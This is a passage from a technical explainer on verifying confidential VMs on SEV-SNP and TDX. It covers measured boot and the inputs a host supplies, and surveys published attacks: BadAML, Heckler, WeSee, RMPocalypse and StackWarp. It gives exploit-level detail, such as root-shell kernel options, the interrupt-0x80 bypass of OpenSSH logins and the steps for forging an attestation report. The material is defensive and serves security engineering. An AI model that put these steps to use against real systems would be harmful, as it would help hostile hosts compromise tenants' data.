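A customer who rents a confidential VM often can't choose its firmware. QEMU's *VMLAUNCHUPDATE Interface Specification* describes how the guest can replace it. The guest starts from the provider's IGVM file, places its own IGVM file in memory and requests a reset. QEMU then rebuilds the guest from the new file, which can contain firmware, kernel, initrd and command line, and the secure processor takes a new measurement. If the host ignores the request, the old measurement remains, so a verifier who expects the new one rejects the guest. The mechanism requires a hypervisor that can reset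 confidential guests, and it is unavailable on TDX, where QEMU has no IGVM support.

### stage0 and Intel's runtime registers

OVMF is a full UEFI implementation, so a verifier has to read a lot of code to learn what it does with the kernel. stage0, which Google's Project Oak wrote in Rust, does less. *Oak stage0* (Saar and Hui, 2025) describes it as a smaller and simpler way to boot confidential VMs on both SEV-SNP and TDX. It is not UEFI firmware, so it can't start a UKI as a UEFI program, and Saar and Hui report problems with the Linux kernel for the same reason.

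Switching to stage0 does not by itself put the kernel into the launch measurement. A verifier also has to check the event log that stage0 passes to the guest. stage0 passes this log by adding arguments to the kernel's command line, and the kernel may crash if the first program in the initrd does not tolerate them.

On TDX, the runtime registers record the kernel after launch, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. This suits a guest that boots from its own disk, because the host does not need to know the kernel in advance. The launch measurement also stays the same after a kernel update.

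In measured direct boot, OVMF halts if the kernel does not match the hash table. Firmware that only extends a register with the kernel's measurement starts the wrong kernel anyway, so the verifier has to compare the registers with reference values before sending anything secret.

The deployer also has to choose the right firmware build. The edk2 documentation in QEMU's source tree describes two configurations for TDX. The first adds TDX support to the general OVMF build, still treats the hypervisor as trusted, and makes measurement into the runtime registers optional. The second is a separate build that treats the hypervisor as untrusted.

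### Calculating the expected measurement

On SEV-SNP, a verifier can calculate the reference value for a measured direct boot with virtee's sev-snp-measure. For a guest with 16 virtual processors, the command might be:

```
sev-snp-measure --mode snp --vcpus 16 --vcpu-type EPYC-Genoa \
    --ovmf OVMF.amdsev.fd \
    --kernel vmlinuz --initrd initrd.img \
    --append "root=/dev/vda ro console=ttyS0"
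```

The tool works through the firmware, the table of hashes and the initial registers, and prints the expected launch measurement as 96 hexadecimal digits. It needs these inputs:

| Input | What the verifier has to know |
| --- | --- |
| Firmware | The exact binary, from a build that has room for the hash table |
| Kernel | The exact file, or the UKI |
| Initrd | The exact file, if QEMU passes one separately |
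| Command line | The exact text given to QEMU's -append option |
| Virtual processors | Their number and the type that QEMU emulates |
| SEV features | The value that the host's KVM sets, if it differs from the tool's default |

The verifier should build these files or get them from a source it trusts. VPSBG publishes its firmware with the source commit and a build script, so that customers can reproduce the binary. The source code must be in the same directory path as in VPSBG's build, because some modules include their file path in the compiled program. VPSBG says it intends to give at least seven days' notice before changing the firmware, so that customers can calculate new reference values.

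Verda's *confidential compute* documentation shows the method on a cloud that rents out GPUs. Verda starts each confidential VM by direct boot with the hashes enabled, and provides a script that compares the report with the output of sev-snp-measure. The script also accounts for the text "initrd=initrd", which both QEMU and sev-snp-measure add to the command line when an initrd is used. Someone who copies the command line from a running guest has to remove that text first, or sev-snp-measure adds it a second time and the measurements differ.

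Verda's script runs inside the guest it checks, reads the kernel, initrd and firmware from that guest's disk, and does not verify the report's signature. It is useful for finding setup mistakes, but a malicious guest could print that the measurements match when they don't. A remote verifier has to do the same calculation on its own machine with its own copies of the files, and also check the signature and nonce.

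### Failures and their symptoms

Some mistakes prevent the guest from starting or produce a mismatch, so the deployer finds out quickly:

| Fault | Symptom |
| --- | --- |
| Hashing is on, but the firmware build has no room for the table | QEMU exits before the guest starts, with the message "guest firmware hashes table area is invalid" |
| The host serves a file that does not match the table | The guest hangs in the firmware |
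| The verifier uses the wrong processor count or type | The guest runs, but its measurement does not match |
| The verifier's command line differs by a single character | The guest runs, but its measurement does not match |

The first fault is common because distributions ship several builds of OVMF. Launchpad's *Add support for QEMU AMD SNP VM Measured linux boot* (2025) describes a user's encounter with it on Ubuntu 25.04, whose package lacked the necessary build. Ubuntu added that build, OVMF.amdsev.fd, to its next release. VPSBG had the same problem with the standard SEV firmware in Proxmox, a widely used virtualisation system, and built its own firmware.

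Switching the hashes off removes the error, but the guest then boots with an unmeasured kernel. Hashing is off by default because QEMU's first version of the feature aborted if the firmware had no area for the table. This broke direct boot with older firmware, so Murik (2021), in *target/i386/sev*, made hashing optional. With an ordinary OVMF build and hashing off, the guest starts normally and its launch measurement matches a reference value calculated from the firmware and processors alone. If OVMF.amdsev.fd finds no table, however, it rejects the files from QEMU and tries another boot option.

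A deployer can test whether the launch measurement covers the command line by adding a harmless word to the command line and restarting the guest. If the measurement stays the same, it does not cover the command line.

Comparing hashes will not reveal a dangerous option that was already on the command line when the deployer calculated the reference value. On many Linux systems, init=/bin/sh starts a root shell instead of the normal system, and rd.break makes an initrd built with the common tool dracut stop and open a root shell. Adding console=ttyS0 sends the console to a serial port, which the host emulates. With both a shell and a serial console, the operator can type commands inside the confidential VM while its attestation report still matches the reference value.

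Leaving out such options may not be enough, because an initrd can also open an emergency shell when it fails to mount the root filesystem. The host can cause that failure by withholding the disk. On dracut systems, rd.shell=0 disables the emergency shell. The verifier has to read the measured command line and find out what the initrd does after an error.

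## ACPI tables, CPUID values and firmware variables supplied by the host

Hashing the kernel, initrd and command line fixes what software the guest starts, but not what machine it runs on. The same firmware image might start with 4 virtual processors and 16 GB of memory in one launch, and with 64 processors, a terabyte of memory and eight GPUs in another. The operator picks the size at launch, so the host has to describe the machine to the guest. Very little of that description enters the launch measurement. The table assumes a guest that QEMU starts with OVMF firmware.

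| Input from the host | What it tells the guest | What SEV-SNP's launch measurement includes | What TDX's MRTD includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory map | Which address ranges contain memory | Nothing | The address of the list, without its contents |
| CPUID values | Which features the processor has | The address, type and permissions of the page, without the values | Nothing |
| ACPI tables | Which processors, interrupt controllers and devices exist, and how to manage their power | Nothing | Nothing |
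| Firmware variables | The boot order, the Secure Boot keys and whether Secure Boot is on | Defaults built into the firmware | The address of the built-in defaults, without their contents |

Leaving these inputs out of the measurement lets a deployer give a guest more memory without calculating a new reference value. The host also gains nothing from many false descriptions. If it claims memory that doesn't exist, for example, the guest crashes, which the host could cause anyway. The dangerous inputs are those that the guest uses to make security decisions or, in the case of ACPI, executes.

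### The CPUID page on SEV-SNP

Software runs the CPUID instruction to find out which features a processor has. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can intercept the instruction and return any values. A hostile hypervisor could hide RDRAND, the instruction that produces random numbers in hardware. If the guest then generated its encryption keys from the timing of interrupts, it would be relying on events that the host controls.

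SEV-SNP makes the hypervisor fix its CPUID answers before the guest starts by writing them into the CPUID page, which has room for 64 entries of 48 bytes each. Asad and colleagues contradict themselves about whether this page is measured. They call it part of the launch measurement in their chapter on communication with the hypervisor, where they describe the guest comparing later answers with a "measured" page. But they write in their chapter on attestation that the measurement leaves out the page's content.

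AMD's firmware specification supports the second account. The secure processor records that the page exists but puts zeros where the hash of its content would go, so two hosts can supply different CPUID values and produce the same launch measurement. The attestation report has fields for the processor's family, model and stepping (its revision), but they describe the physical chip, not the table the guest received.

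The secure processor checks the values instead of hashing them:

1. It goes through the entries and picks out those in the standard range (0000_0000 to 0000_FFFF in hexadecimal) and the extended range (8000_0000 to 8000_FFFF). It does not check any others, which include the range that hypervisors use to describe themselves.
2. It compares each selected entry with a policy that AMD publishes in a separate processor manual.
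3. If it finds an insecure value, it writes an acceptable one in its place and returns an error. It neither encrypts the page nor adds it to the measurement.
4. If all the values pass, it adds the page's record to the running hash and encrypts the page with the guest's key.

After an error, the hypervisor can submit the corrected page, and the report does not record the first attempt. AMD notes that some entries have several acceptable values, so a table that passes the check is one AMD considers safe, but it may differ from the one the deployer expected.

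The guest must use the CPUID table for it to offer any protection. Linux answers most CPUID requests from the table without consulting the hypervisor, apart from a few values such as the identifier of each virtual processor. Michael Roth of AMD, who wrote the Linux documentation for this feature, lists two further protections. The guest learns the table's address from measured firmware. Because the table's page is encrypted and the guest has validated it, any later tampering by the host produces garbage or triggers an exception.

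The Linux kernel documentation warns that the CPUID table protects the guest only if the kernel uses it at every stage of the boot. If an early stage gets CPUID values directly from the hypervisor instead, the host can supply false ones that attestation will not reveal. A verifier can check for this by reading the source code of the measured firmware and kernel. Linux also refuses to continue as an encrypted guest if RDRAND appears to be missing. A deployer who depends on another CPU feature can add a similar check to the initrd, where the launch measurement will cover it.

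On TDX, the TDX module handles most CPUID requests. For the rest, the processor notifies the guest, and Linux requests values from the host only for the range reserved for hypervisor information, treating the remaining values as zero.

### Why ACPI tables can carry an attack

Operating systems use the Advanced Configuration and Power Interface (ACPI) standard to discover hardware and manage its power. Some ACPI tables contain only data, such as a list of processors and interrupt controllers. Others contain programs in ACPI Machine Language (AML), a bytecode that the guest's kernel interprets when, for example, it initialises a device or certain hardware events occur.

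AML exists to operate hardware, much of which software accesses through memory addresses, so the language lets a table's author read or write whatever is at a chosen address. On a physical computer this adds little risk, because the tables come from the machine's own firmware. In a virtual machine, QEMU generates the tables to match the memory, processors and devices that the operator chose on its command line. QEMU passes the tables to OVMF through fw_cfg, the emulated device that also supplies the kernel in a direct boot, and OVMF hands the tables to the kernel.

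### BadAML

Researchers in Japan turned this into an attack on confidential VMs, which they presented at Black Hat Europe in *AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs* (2024) and described in full in *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025). *BadAML* assumes a malicious cloud provider who controls the host and its hypervisor. The attacker does not need physical access, a processor flaw or a bug in the guest's own programs.

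A malicious host can add an ACPI table containing hostile AML bytecode to the ones the guest normally receives. When the guest kernel interprets the bytecode, it can read and write any of the guest's memory, including private pages. Encryption doesn't prevent this because the bytecode runs inside the guest, where the processor decrypts private pages for the interpreter as it would for any other kernel code. The attacker can then change the kernel or the programs it is about to start.

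Takekoshi and colleagues built working exploits for Linux and Windows. In the Linux exploit, the bytecode alters a startup script in the initrd while the kernel is booting, which gives the attacker a root shell on the serial console.

The host can change the ACPI tables without changing the launch measurement, because the guest fetches them after the hash is final. Measured direct boot doesn't catch the change either, since QEMU's hash table has no entry for them. OVMF checks the initrd against its hash and starts the kernel, and bytecode in the ACPI tables then edits the initrd in memory. An attacker who controls the kernel can put their own public key in a genuine attestation report and read whatever users encrypt to it.

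According to Takekoshi and colleagues, earlier attacks on confidential VMs depended on a particular processor or operating system. BadAML needs only a guest that takes ACPI tables from its host and runs the code in them, as most confidential VMs do. Besides fw_cfg, Takekoshi and colleagues name two mechanisms on Microsoft's Azure through which a host passes such configuration to a guest.

The researchers also tested a defence on 18 configurations of confidential VMs from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, running Linux and Windows on both SEV-SNP and TDX. These tests are limited evidence about the attack because, as Meyer (2026) points out in *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML*, the researchers did not control the cloud providers' hosts. They loaded the hostile table from inside the guest, through a Linux feature for updating ACPI tables from the initrd. The tests therefore show what the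 bytecode can do once a kernel runs it, but not that each provider's firmware would deliver a hostile table from the host. The Linux exploit also relied on an uncompressed initrd and on memory addresses that the researchers had looked up beforehand.

### The attack on Contrast and the fix

Meyer works on Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Contrast runs each pod, a group of containers that run together, in its own confidential VM. It uses QEMU, KVM and OVMF on hardware that the customer controls, so Meyer's team could act as the hostile host and carry out the whole attack. They passed the extra table to QEMU with a single option on the command line, which Contrast's design already treats as untrusted.

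The team had also found that the initrd's position in memory changed with the platform, the memory size and even small edits to the image. Instead of relying on a known address, its bytecode searched the guest's memory for a marker file and overwrote the start of it. The test was still easier than a real attack, because the team had put the marker file in the initrd and turned off compression. But the table came from the host and changed private memory in the guest, which removes the main doubt about the original experiment. Edgeless now runs the attack as an automated test of each new version.

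*Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026), a GitHub advisory from 24 March, rates the problem as high severity and lists every version of Contrast before 1.18.0 as affected. The security company Corgea, which reproduces the advisory under the same title, names two affected platforms. Both use SEV-SNP, and one is for machines with GPUs. The advisory also describes the weakness as generic in confidential VMs that use ACPI.

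Version 1.18.0 restricts the AML interpreter, using a design proposed by Takekoshi and colleagues. Before each memory access by AML, the kernel checks whether the page is private. If it is, a read returns zero and a write has no effect. AML can still access shared pages, which the guest leaves unencrypted to exchange data with devices. The host can already read and write those pages, so the attacker gains nothing. With the restriction on, Meyer's test attack ran to the end but left the marker file's content unchanged.

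The fix is in the kernel, so installing it changes the guest's reference values. A verifier that still accepts an older version's values will also accept a guest vulnerable to the attack.

Edgeless maintains the change as its own patch to Linux. *ACPI*, a 134-line patch that Bertrand Foing sent to the kernel's developers in April 2026, proposed a similar check for the standard kernel. It blocks AML from accessing private pages in both SEV-SNP and TDX guests and returns an error instead of failing silently. If the kernel can't determine whether a page is private, the patch denies access. By mid-June the patch had received no replies on the mailing-list tracker Patchew, and Foing had not posted a second version. Contrast was still using its own patch at the end of July. A recent version number doesn't guarantee that a kernel includes the check, so deployers should look for it in the source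 of the kernel they build.

### Measuring the tables

A platform can record the ACPI tables and leave the verifier to judge them. Intel's guest firmware could already do this before BadAML was published. On TDX, OVMF hashes the tables into the first runtime register, RTMR 0, before the kernel runs them. For this reason, the Contrast advisory lists the TDX version as unaffected.

The guest still runs the hostile bytecode even though RTMR 0 records it, so protection depends on a verifier noticing the unexpected value and withholding the prompt or the key. Bytecode that has taken over the kernel can extend RTMR 0 further but can't return it to the expected value. A verifier who checks only MRTD, or who accepts any value in RTMR 0, is as exposed as one on SEV-SNP. These measurements are optional in the general OVMF build, which may not make them.

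RTMR 0 is harder to predict than MRTD because it depends on the machine as well as the software:

| Change by the operator | Inputs that can change with it |
| --- | --- |
| More memory | Memory map, ACPI tables |
| More virtual processors | ACPI tables |
| Another GPU or disk | ACPI tables |
| New version of QEMU | ACPI tables |
| New Secure Boot key | Firmware variables |

Suppose a provider offers four processor counts, four memory sizes and three GPU counts, and is running two versions of QEMU during an upgrade. If every combination is possible and produces different ACPI tables, the verifier needs 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 values of RTMR 0 for the same guest software. Providers usually reduce this number by selling only a few fixed sizes, but each host upgrade can still change every value.

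Edgeless decided against this approach for Contrast because someone would have to audit every permitted version of the tables. It also considered sending the tables to the verifier, which would parse them and decide whether they were legitimate. That would be easier to audit, but the verifier would need code to derive the right tables for each workload. Takekoshi and colleagues raise the more basic question of who should audit tables from a cloud the customer doesn't trust. Matching a reference value copied from a running machine shows only that later machines have the same tables, and the first set may already have been malicious.

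According to Meyer, AMD's security bulletin on BadAML recommends measuring or sanitising the ACPI tables on SEV-SNP. It suggests a virtual TPM in place of runtime registers and points to COCONUT-SVSM, a small program that can provide one and runs inside the guest at a higher privilege level than the kernel. Meyer objects that COCONUT-SVSM isn't ready for production and that cloud providers generally don't offer it. An audit of WhatsApp's confidential AI service found that its measurements left out the ACPI tables.

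### The memory description on TDX

TDX guests receive their memory map in the TD Hand-Off Block (TD HOB). Intel's design guide for TDX guest firmware (2023) describes it as a series of records, some of which list the memory ranges the host has provided. The host places the TD HOB in the guest's initial memory without hashing its contents. Hashing them would make MRTD differ for every memory size.

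The firmware has to read this list very early to know which memory it can use. A false list could mark memory that holds the firmware's own data as free, so that the guest later overwrites it. OVMF checks that the records are well formed and of permitted types, and stops if they aren't. It also hashes the list into RTMR 0, so a verifier can detect a list that passes these checks but differs from the expected one.

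RTMR 0 combines the measurements of the ACPI tables, the memory list and other settings, so a wrong value does not show which of them changed. The event log has a separate entry for each, which a verifier can examine after confirming that the log matches the register.

On SEV-SNP, QEMU supplies the memory map through fw_cfg, so the attestation report does not reflect it. The hardware's protection against swapped pages limits what the host can do with a false map, but the guest's measured code has to catch any other inconsistency.

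### Validating, generating and restricting

The guest can inspect an input and reject anything dangerous instead of hashing it. This works fairly well for CPUID, because the format is simple and the processor manufacturer knows which values are safe. It is harder for AML, which is a full programming language, because no general method can predict what an arbitrary AML program will do.

Edgeless tried a partial check of the ACPI tables in OVMF. The firmware compared the fixed-format tables with the ACPI specification. For tables with AML, it accepted only the few memory regions that Contrast's normal tables use, and it blocked instructions that load further tables. The team abandoned the check as the rules became more complicated. It would have had to maintain the list of allowed regions, and QEMU can supply instructions that make the firmware rewrite parts of a table after the check.

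A deployer can build a fixed set of ACPI tables into the guest firmware and have the firmware ignore the host's tables. The launch measurement then covers the tables the guest uses. But the guest can use only the hardware those tables describe, so each machine size needs its own firmware image and reference value. Edgeless rejected this approach for Contrast, which has to support devices that the host adds dynamically. The restriction matters less for an inference service that always runs on one type of machine with the same number of GPUs.

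Turning ACPI off altogether also removes the attack but is much more disruptive. According to Meyer, the guest may then fail to recognise multiple processors, PCI devices and interrupt controllers, among other things. Servers normally connect their GPUs over PCI, so an inference server could lose access to its GPUs.

Contrast restricts AML to shared memory, which limits the damage that hostile tables can do. The verifier therefore needs reference values only for the kernel that enforces the restriction, not for the tables. The processor's encryption setting for each page determines whether AML can access it, so nobody has to maintain a list of permitted addresses. In tests by Takekoshi and colleagues, legitimate AML used only unencrypted memory. However, Meyer notes that their version of the restriction lets AML read parts of the UEFI firmware on Azure, an exception that Contrast left out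 because it did not need it.

The extra lookup made each memory access by AML 14.7% slower on Linux and 75.8% slower on Windows. AML makes few such accesses, most of them during boot, and Takekoshi and colleagues consider the slowdown negligible. The Linux version took 396 lines of code. On Windows they had to patch the compiled interpreter, because the source isn't public. A customer who rents a Windows guest can't easily do the same and would depend on Microsoft for the change.

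For an inference service on SEV-SNP, the restriction is the most practical of these defences today, because it works with existing clouds and firmware as long as the deployer can choose the kernel. It is also worth having on TDX. A verifier there can check RTMR 0 and refuse a guest with unexpected tables, but the restriction also protects users whose verifier does not check that register.

### Firmware variables and Secure Boot settings

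UEFI firmware keeps its settings in variables that survive a restart. They include the boot order, a switch for Secure Boot, the keys and program hashes that Secure Boot accepts, and a list of programs it must refuse. A physical computer stores these variables in a flash chip, but for an ordinary virtual machine, the host stores them in a file, which it can edit whenever the guest is off.

UEFI requires a signature on changes to the Secure Boot keys, but the firmware enforces this rule only on changes made through it. A host that directly edits the file storing the variables bypasses the rule. It could switch Secure Boot off, or add its own key and then start a kernel signed with that key. It could also restore an older copy of the file, which would remove recent entries from the list of refused programs and let a kernel with known bugs start again. If the guest boots through shim, the host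 could also add a key to the separate variable from which shim accepts additional keys.

QEMU's documentation warns that the launch measurement in the older SEV doesn't cover the variable store, so the deployer must build stateless firmware, which doesn't use one. This firmware starts every boot with the defaults in its own measured image. The defence is the same as building fixed ACPI tables into the firmware, but the drawbacks are much smaller here because a server that always boots the same image rarely needs saved settings. To change a Secure Boot key, the deployer builds new firmware and publishes a new reference value. An IGVM file that contains both the firmware and the keys gives the same result without rebuilding the firmware.

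Intel's TDX firmware image has one part for code and another for configuration, which holds the default variables. The launch measurement, MRTD, covers only the contents of the code part. As the firmware starts, it hashes the configuration part into a runtime register, RTMR 0, and later adds the Secure Boot switch, keys and boot options. The deployer can therefore change a Secure Boot key without changing MRTD, and a verifier who ignores RTMR 0 won't notice if the host does the same. Unlike the ACPI tables, the keys don't depend on the size of the machine, so the deployer can predict their event log entries once and reuse them on every machine.

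Measured direct boot limits the effect of these variables because the hash table fixes the kernel regardless of the Secure Boot settings, except on older firmware that falls back to a stored boot option when the fetch fails. A guest that boots from its own disk has no hash table. If it relies on Secure Boot to control which kernel runs, a verifier cannot identify the kernel without checking the Secure Boot keys.

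## The hypervisor, host kernel and emulated devices

SEV-SNP and TDX reports contain no hash of the hypervisor, the host's kernel or the program that emulates the guest's devices. The hypervisor supplies the guest's tables and variables at boot and keeps running for as long as the guest does.

AMD and Intel deliberately left the hypervisor, host kernel and emulated devices out of the launch measurement. Both designs treat the host as an attacker, and if the processor protects the guest's secrets from a hostile host, it doesn't matter which host it is. Leaving these components out also means a provider can usually patch its hypervisor without giving customers new reference values. One exception is a KVM upgrade that changes the SEV features field.

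The report does identify the parts of the platform that isolate the virtual machine from the host. On SEV-SNP, it contains version numbers for the secure processor's firmware and the microcode, the updatable code inside the main processor. On TDX, it contains the TDX module's hash and security version.

Ignoring the host's identity is therefore safe if the guest safely handles everything the host sends it and the isolation works. Researchers have broken SEV-SNP guests by exploiting failures of each condition.

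### What the host still controls

| Under the host's control | What a hostile host can do to a running guest |
| --- | --- |
| Scheduling | Pause a virtual processor at a chosen moment and watch what the guest does next |
| Interrupts | Make the guest's kernel run a particular routine at a particular moment |
| Device responses | Return any value when the guest reads from an emulated disk, network card or clock |
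| Shared memory | Read it, and change it even while the guest is using it |
| Availability | Slow the guest down or stop it |

The host can learn about a guest's activity by controlling its scheduling and memory. It decides which physical memory backs each guest page, so it can take a page away and learn when the guest next touches it. Encryption hides the page's content, but the order in which a program touches its pages often shows what the program is doing. Wilke showed in a doctoral dissertation that a host can advance an SEV-SNP guest one instruction at a time. TDX has a built-in defence meant to detect and prevent such single-stepping, but Wilke found a flaw in the detection.

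### Heckler and WeSee

An interrupt makes a processor pause its current work and run a kernel routine called a handler. Guests need interrupts from timers, disks and network cards, and the host has to deliver them. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that the host could also deliver interrupts that no device should raise.

*Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) sent all 256 interrupt numbers to test guests. SEV-SNP let every one through, and twelve affected programs inside the guest. TDX blocked nearly all the low numbers, which x86 processors reserve for exceptions such as division by zero. The only harmful number it let through was 0x80.

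Old 32-bit Linux programs use interrupt 0x80 to request a service from the kernel. The program puts the number of the service in a register called eax, and the kernel puts the result in the same register. The attack on OpenSSH, the standard remote login server, works like this:

1. The attacker tries to log in with a wrong password.
2. The server's password check fails and leaves a 0 in eax.
3. The host, which has followed the server's progress through its page accesses, injects interrupt 0x80 at that moment.
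4. The kernel takes the 0 for a service number, tries to run that service and puts the error code −4 in eax.
5. The server finds a value other than 0 in eax and lets the attacker in.

A similar attack on sudo, the program that grants administrator rights, gave the host root access to the guest, even though the guest's software matched its launch measurement.

The other eleven interrupts could distort the results of calculations on SEV-SNP, but the evidence for that is weaker. An attack on a C program had an average success rate of 41.6%. For programs in Java and Julia, the researchers added a waiting loop to the target function, which made it much easier to hit.

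In *WeSee*, the same group (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) then examined an exception that AMD had added for confidential VMs. When the guest runs an instruction that needs the hypervisor's help, the processor raises exception 29, known as #VC. The guest's handler looks up the reason, copies the relevant registers into shared memory and copies the hypervisor's answer back. The researchers found that the host could inject #VC itself and make up the reason. If the false reason was a call to the hypervisor, the handler gave the host the content of a register, which might be part of a key. If it was a read from a device, the handler wrote a value of the host's choice into the guest's memory. By chaining these steps, the researchers disabled a firewall, opened a root shell and extracted the nginx server's encryption keys for web connections, the kind of keys that protect users' prompts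 on their way to an inference service.

The fixes went into the guest's kernel. On TDX, Linux now checks whether an interrupt 0x80 came from outside the guest. On SEV-SNP, it disables support for 32-bit programs by default, and its #VC handler compares the stated reason with the instruction the guest was executing. According to SC Media's *Novel Ahoi attacks could compromise confidential VMs*, AMD attributed the problem to Linux's implementation of SEV-SNP, and the flaw did not affect Azure or Amazon's cloud.

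*Heckler* (Schlüter, 2024) argues that the hardware should filter interrupts. Eleven interrupts still had no fix on SEV-SNP when Schlüter presented the work at a conference that summer, and they support this view. For example, the kernel might have to repeat a calculation to tell a genuine arithmetic error from an injected one.

A verifier can find out whether a guest has the kernel fixes only by identifying its kernel.

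### Filtering interrupts

AMD has designed three ways to limit what the host can inject:

- **Restricted Injection** allows the host to inject only exception 28, which works as a doorbell. The host lists the actual interrupts in a queue in shared memory, and the guest collects them from there. Schlüter and colleagues objected that this changes how interrupts arrive without filtering them, and the guest software they examined accepted whatever was in the queue.
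- **Alternate Injection** puts COCONUT-SVSM or a similar program between the host and the guest's kernel. The program emulates the interrupt controller and can drop interrupts that the kernel does not want. Wang (2026), in *Alternate Injection*, posted the patches for Linux guests in July 2026.
- **Secure AVIC** filters in hardware. The guest marks in a page of its own memory which interrupts it will accept from the host.

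Linux added guest support for Secure AVIC in version 6.18 (*History log of /linux/arch/x86/kernel/apic/x2apic_savic.c*). The feature also needs hypervisor support, and KVM's developers were still discussing draft patches in July 2026. That month, Lendacky (2026, *x86/kvm*) questioned how one of the patches would affect the hypervisor. A deployer who rents machines therefore can't assume that either filtering mode is available.

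If a provider offers one of these modes, the launch measurement shows whether it was on at launch, because the host enables the modes in the SEV features field, which the measurement covers.

Arm's design has filtered exceptions from the start. The Realm Management Monitor passes on only two of the four classes, and Schlüter and colleagues found no harmful handlers in their tests.

### Hardening the guest against its devices

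An interrupt carries only a number, but a device sends data that the guest's drivers have to interpret. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* explains that all of a TDX guest's memory starts out private, and that drivers let this data in by converting the pages they need for emulated devices to shared memory. It advises kernel developers to trust shared pages no more than the memory of an ordinary user program.

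Many drivers predate this rule and trust the device. Suppose a network driver provides a buffer of 2,048 bytes and the emulated card reports that it has delivered 60,000. A driver that uses this length without checking it will read far past the end of the buffer. If the driver checks the length in shared memory and then reads it again, the host can change it in between. The driver has to copy the length into private memory first, then check and use the copy.

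Deployers can reduce this exposure by building a guest kernel with fewer drivers. A general-purpose Linux distribution includes thousands, and the host influences which ones run by choosing which devices to present. An inference server may need only a disk, a network card and a GPU. If the kernel contains only the drivers for those devices and cannot load others, the host has far less code to attack.

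Fuzzing tests the drivers that remain. The tester replaces a device with a program that returns random or slightly corrupted answers, runs the driver against it many thousands of times and investigates every crash. This finds memory errors well, but it is much less likely to find a driver that accepts a plausible false answer, because nothing crashes. To detect false answers, the guest needs cryptography, such as TLS for network traffic and hashes for disk contents. It cannot check the time of day this way if its only source is the host's clock, so a host could turn the clock back to make an expired certificate look valid.

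### RMPocalypse

None of this hardening helps if the host can change the guest's private memory or registers directly. On SEV-SNP, the reverse map table (RMP) is supposed to prevent that. It records the owner of each page of physical memory, and the processor checks it before every write. A server with 4 TB of memory needs a 16 GB table, which is too big to keep on the chip, so AMD puts it in ordinary memory, where the table's own entries protect it.

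The table can't protect itself until it is complete. While the secure processor fills it in, a temporary barrier at the memory controller blocks writes from the main processor's cores. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) describes a way around the barrier. A hostile host prepares a write in the processor's cache during the setup, waits until the barrier is gone and then flushes the cache to memory. A single 8-byte write is enough to disable the table's self-protection, after which the host can rewrite any entry.

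The researchers used this to forge an attestation report:

1. The host starts a harmless guest and saves the encrypted launch measurement from the page where the secure processor keeps its records about that guest.
2. It starts a second guest from an image with a backdoor, and has the secure processor keep its records at the same physical address.
3. When the second guest requests a report, the host overwrites its encrypted measurement with the saved one.
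4. The secure processor decrypts the measurement and signs a genuine report that describes the harmless guest.

The swap succeeds because the secure processor encrypts its records without checking whether anyone has altered them, and it keeps the same key until the machine restarts.

In a second attack, the host waited until a guest had passed attestation and then switched on its debug mode, which let the host read all of the guest's memory. The debug bit is stored in an encrypted record. The host can't choose what an altered record decrypts to, but each random change has a 50% chance of flipping the bit. Ten attempts are enough 99.9% of the time and take at most 7.2 milliseconds. The user's attestation report still shows that debugging is off, and the host can restore the original record afterwards.

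Schlüter and Shinde confirmed the flaw on AMD's Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. They proposed either moving the barrier to the processor's cores or flushing the caches before lifting it. AMD described the problem as a race condition and had released fixes by the time the paper appeared in October 2025, according to a customer notice from the server manufacturer MiTAC Computing (2025).

### StackWarp

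Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) lets a modern processor core run two threads at once, and a cloud host may run its own code on one thread while a guest uses the other. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found an undocumented control bit, shared by the two threads, that switches off the core's stack engine. This circuit tracks the stack pointer, the register a program uses to find its local data and the address to return to after a function call. The processor doesn't synchronise the change properly between the threads, so a host that flips the bit at the right time can shift the guest's stack pointer by a predictable amount without touching the guest's memory.

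The researchers recovered an RSA private key, bypassed OpenSSH's password check and gained administrator rights in two ways. AMD scores the flaw 3.2 or 4.6 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system, and lists no loss of confidentiality under either version. That is hard to reconcile with a stolen private key, so a verifier shouldn't use these scores to decide which fixes to require.

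AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes the fix as a microcode update that stops the hypervisor from setting the bit. AMD released the update to manufacturers in July 2025 and disclosed the flaw publicly in January 2026. For about six months, verifiers who hadn't been told about the flaw had no reason to require the update. Turning SMT off also prevents the attack. An SEV-SNP report shows whether SMT is on, and a guest's policy can forbid SMT.

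### Finding a missing fix in the report

The TCB version field in an SEV-SNP report has a separate number for each updatable part of the trusted computing base (TCB), the parts of the platform that security depends on. For StackWarp, the verifier checks the microcode number against AMD's minimum, which is DE in hexadecimal on the processors AMD codenamed Milan, 56 on Genoa and 51 on Turin. The numbers are not comparable between models, so the verifier also needs to know which model produced the report. AMD added these minimums to its bulletin six weeks after first publishing it.

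The Linux kernel documentation lists a command that lets the hypervisor set the TCB version shown in attestation reports. The secure processor accepts an older version than the one it is running but not a newer one, so a host can't use the command to fake an update.

Version numbers don't cover every fix. AMD's *IOMMU Write Buffer Vulnerability* describes a flaw whose fix requires updating both the firmware and the operating system, then restarting the guest. For cases like this, the attestation report has a set of mitigation bits, one for each fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) uses both version numbers and mitigation bits for a flaw that let a host redirect memory accesses meant for devices.

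| Flaw | Where the fix is | What the verifier checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heckler (interrupt 0x80) and WeSee | Guest kernel | The kernel's hash, wherever the platform records it |
| RMPocalypse | Secure processor's firmware | Firmware numbers in the TCB version |
| StackWarp | Microcode | Microcode number in the TCB version |
| Routing misconfiguration | Secure processor's firmware | SNP number in the TCB version, plus a mitigation bit on EPYC 7003 processors |
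| IOMMU write buffer | Firmware and operating system | Mitigation bit |

Without these checks, a matching launch measurement is weak evidence of what is running. On a machine still vulnerable to RMPocalypse, the host can start any image and make its measurement match the expected value.

### Evidence about the host

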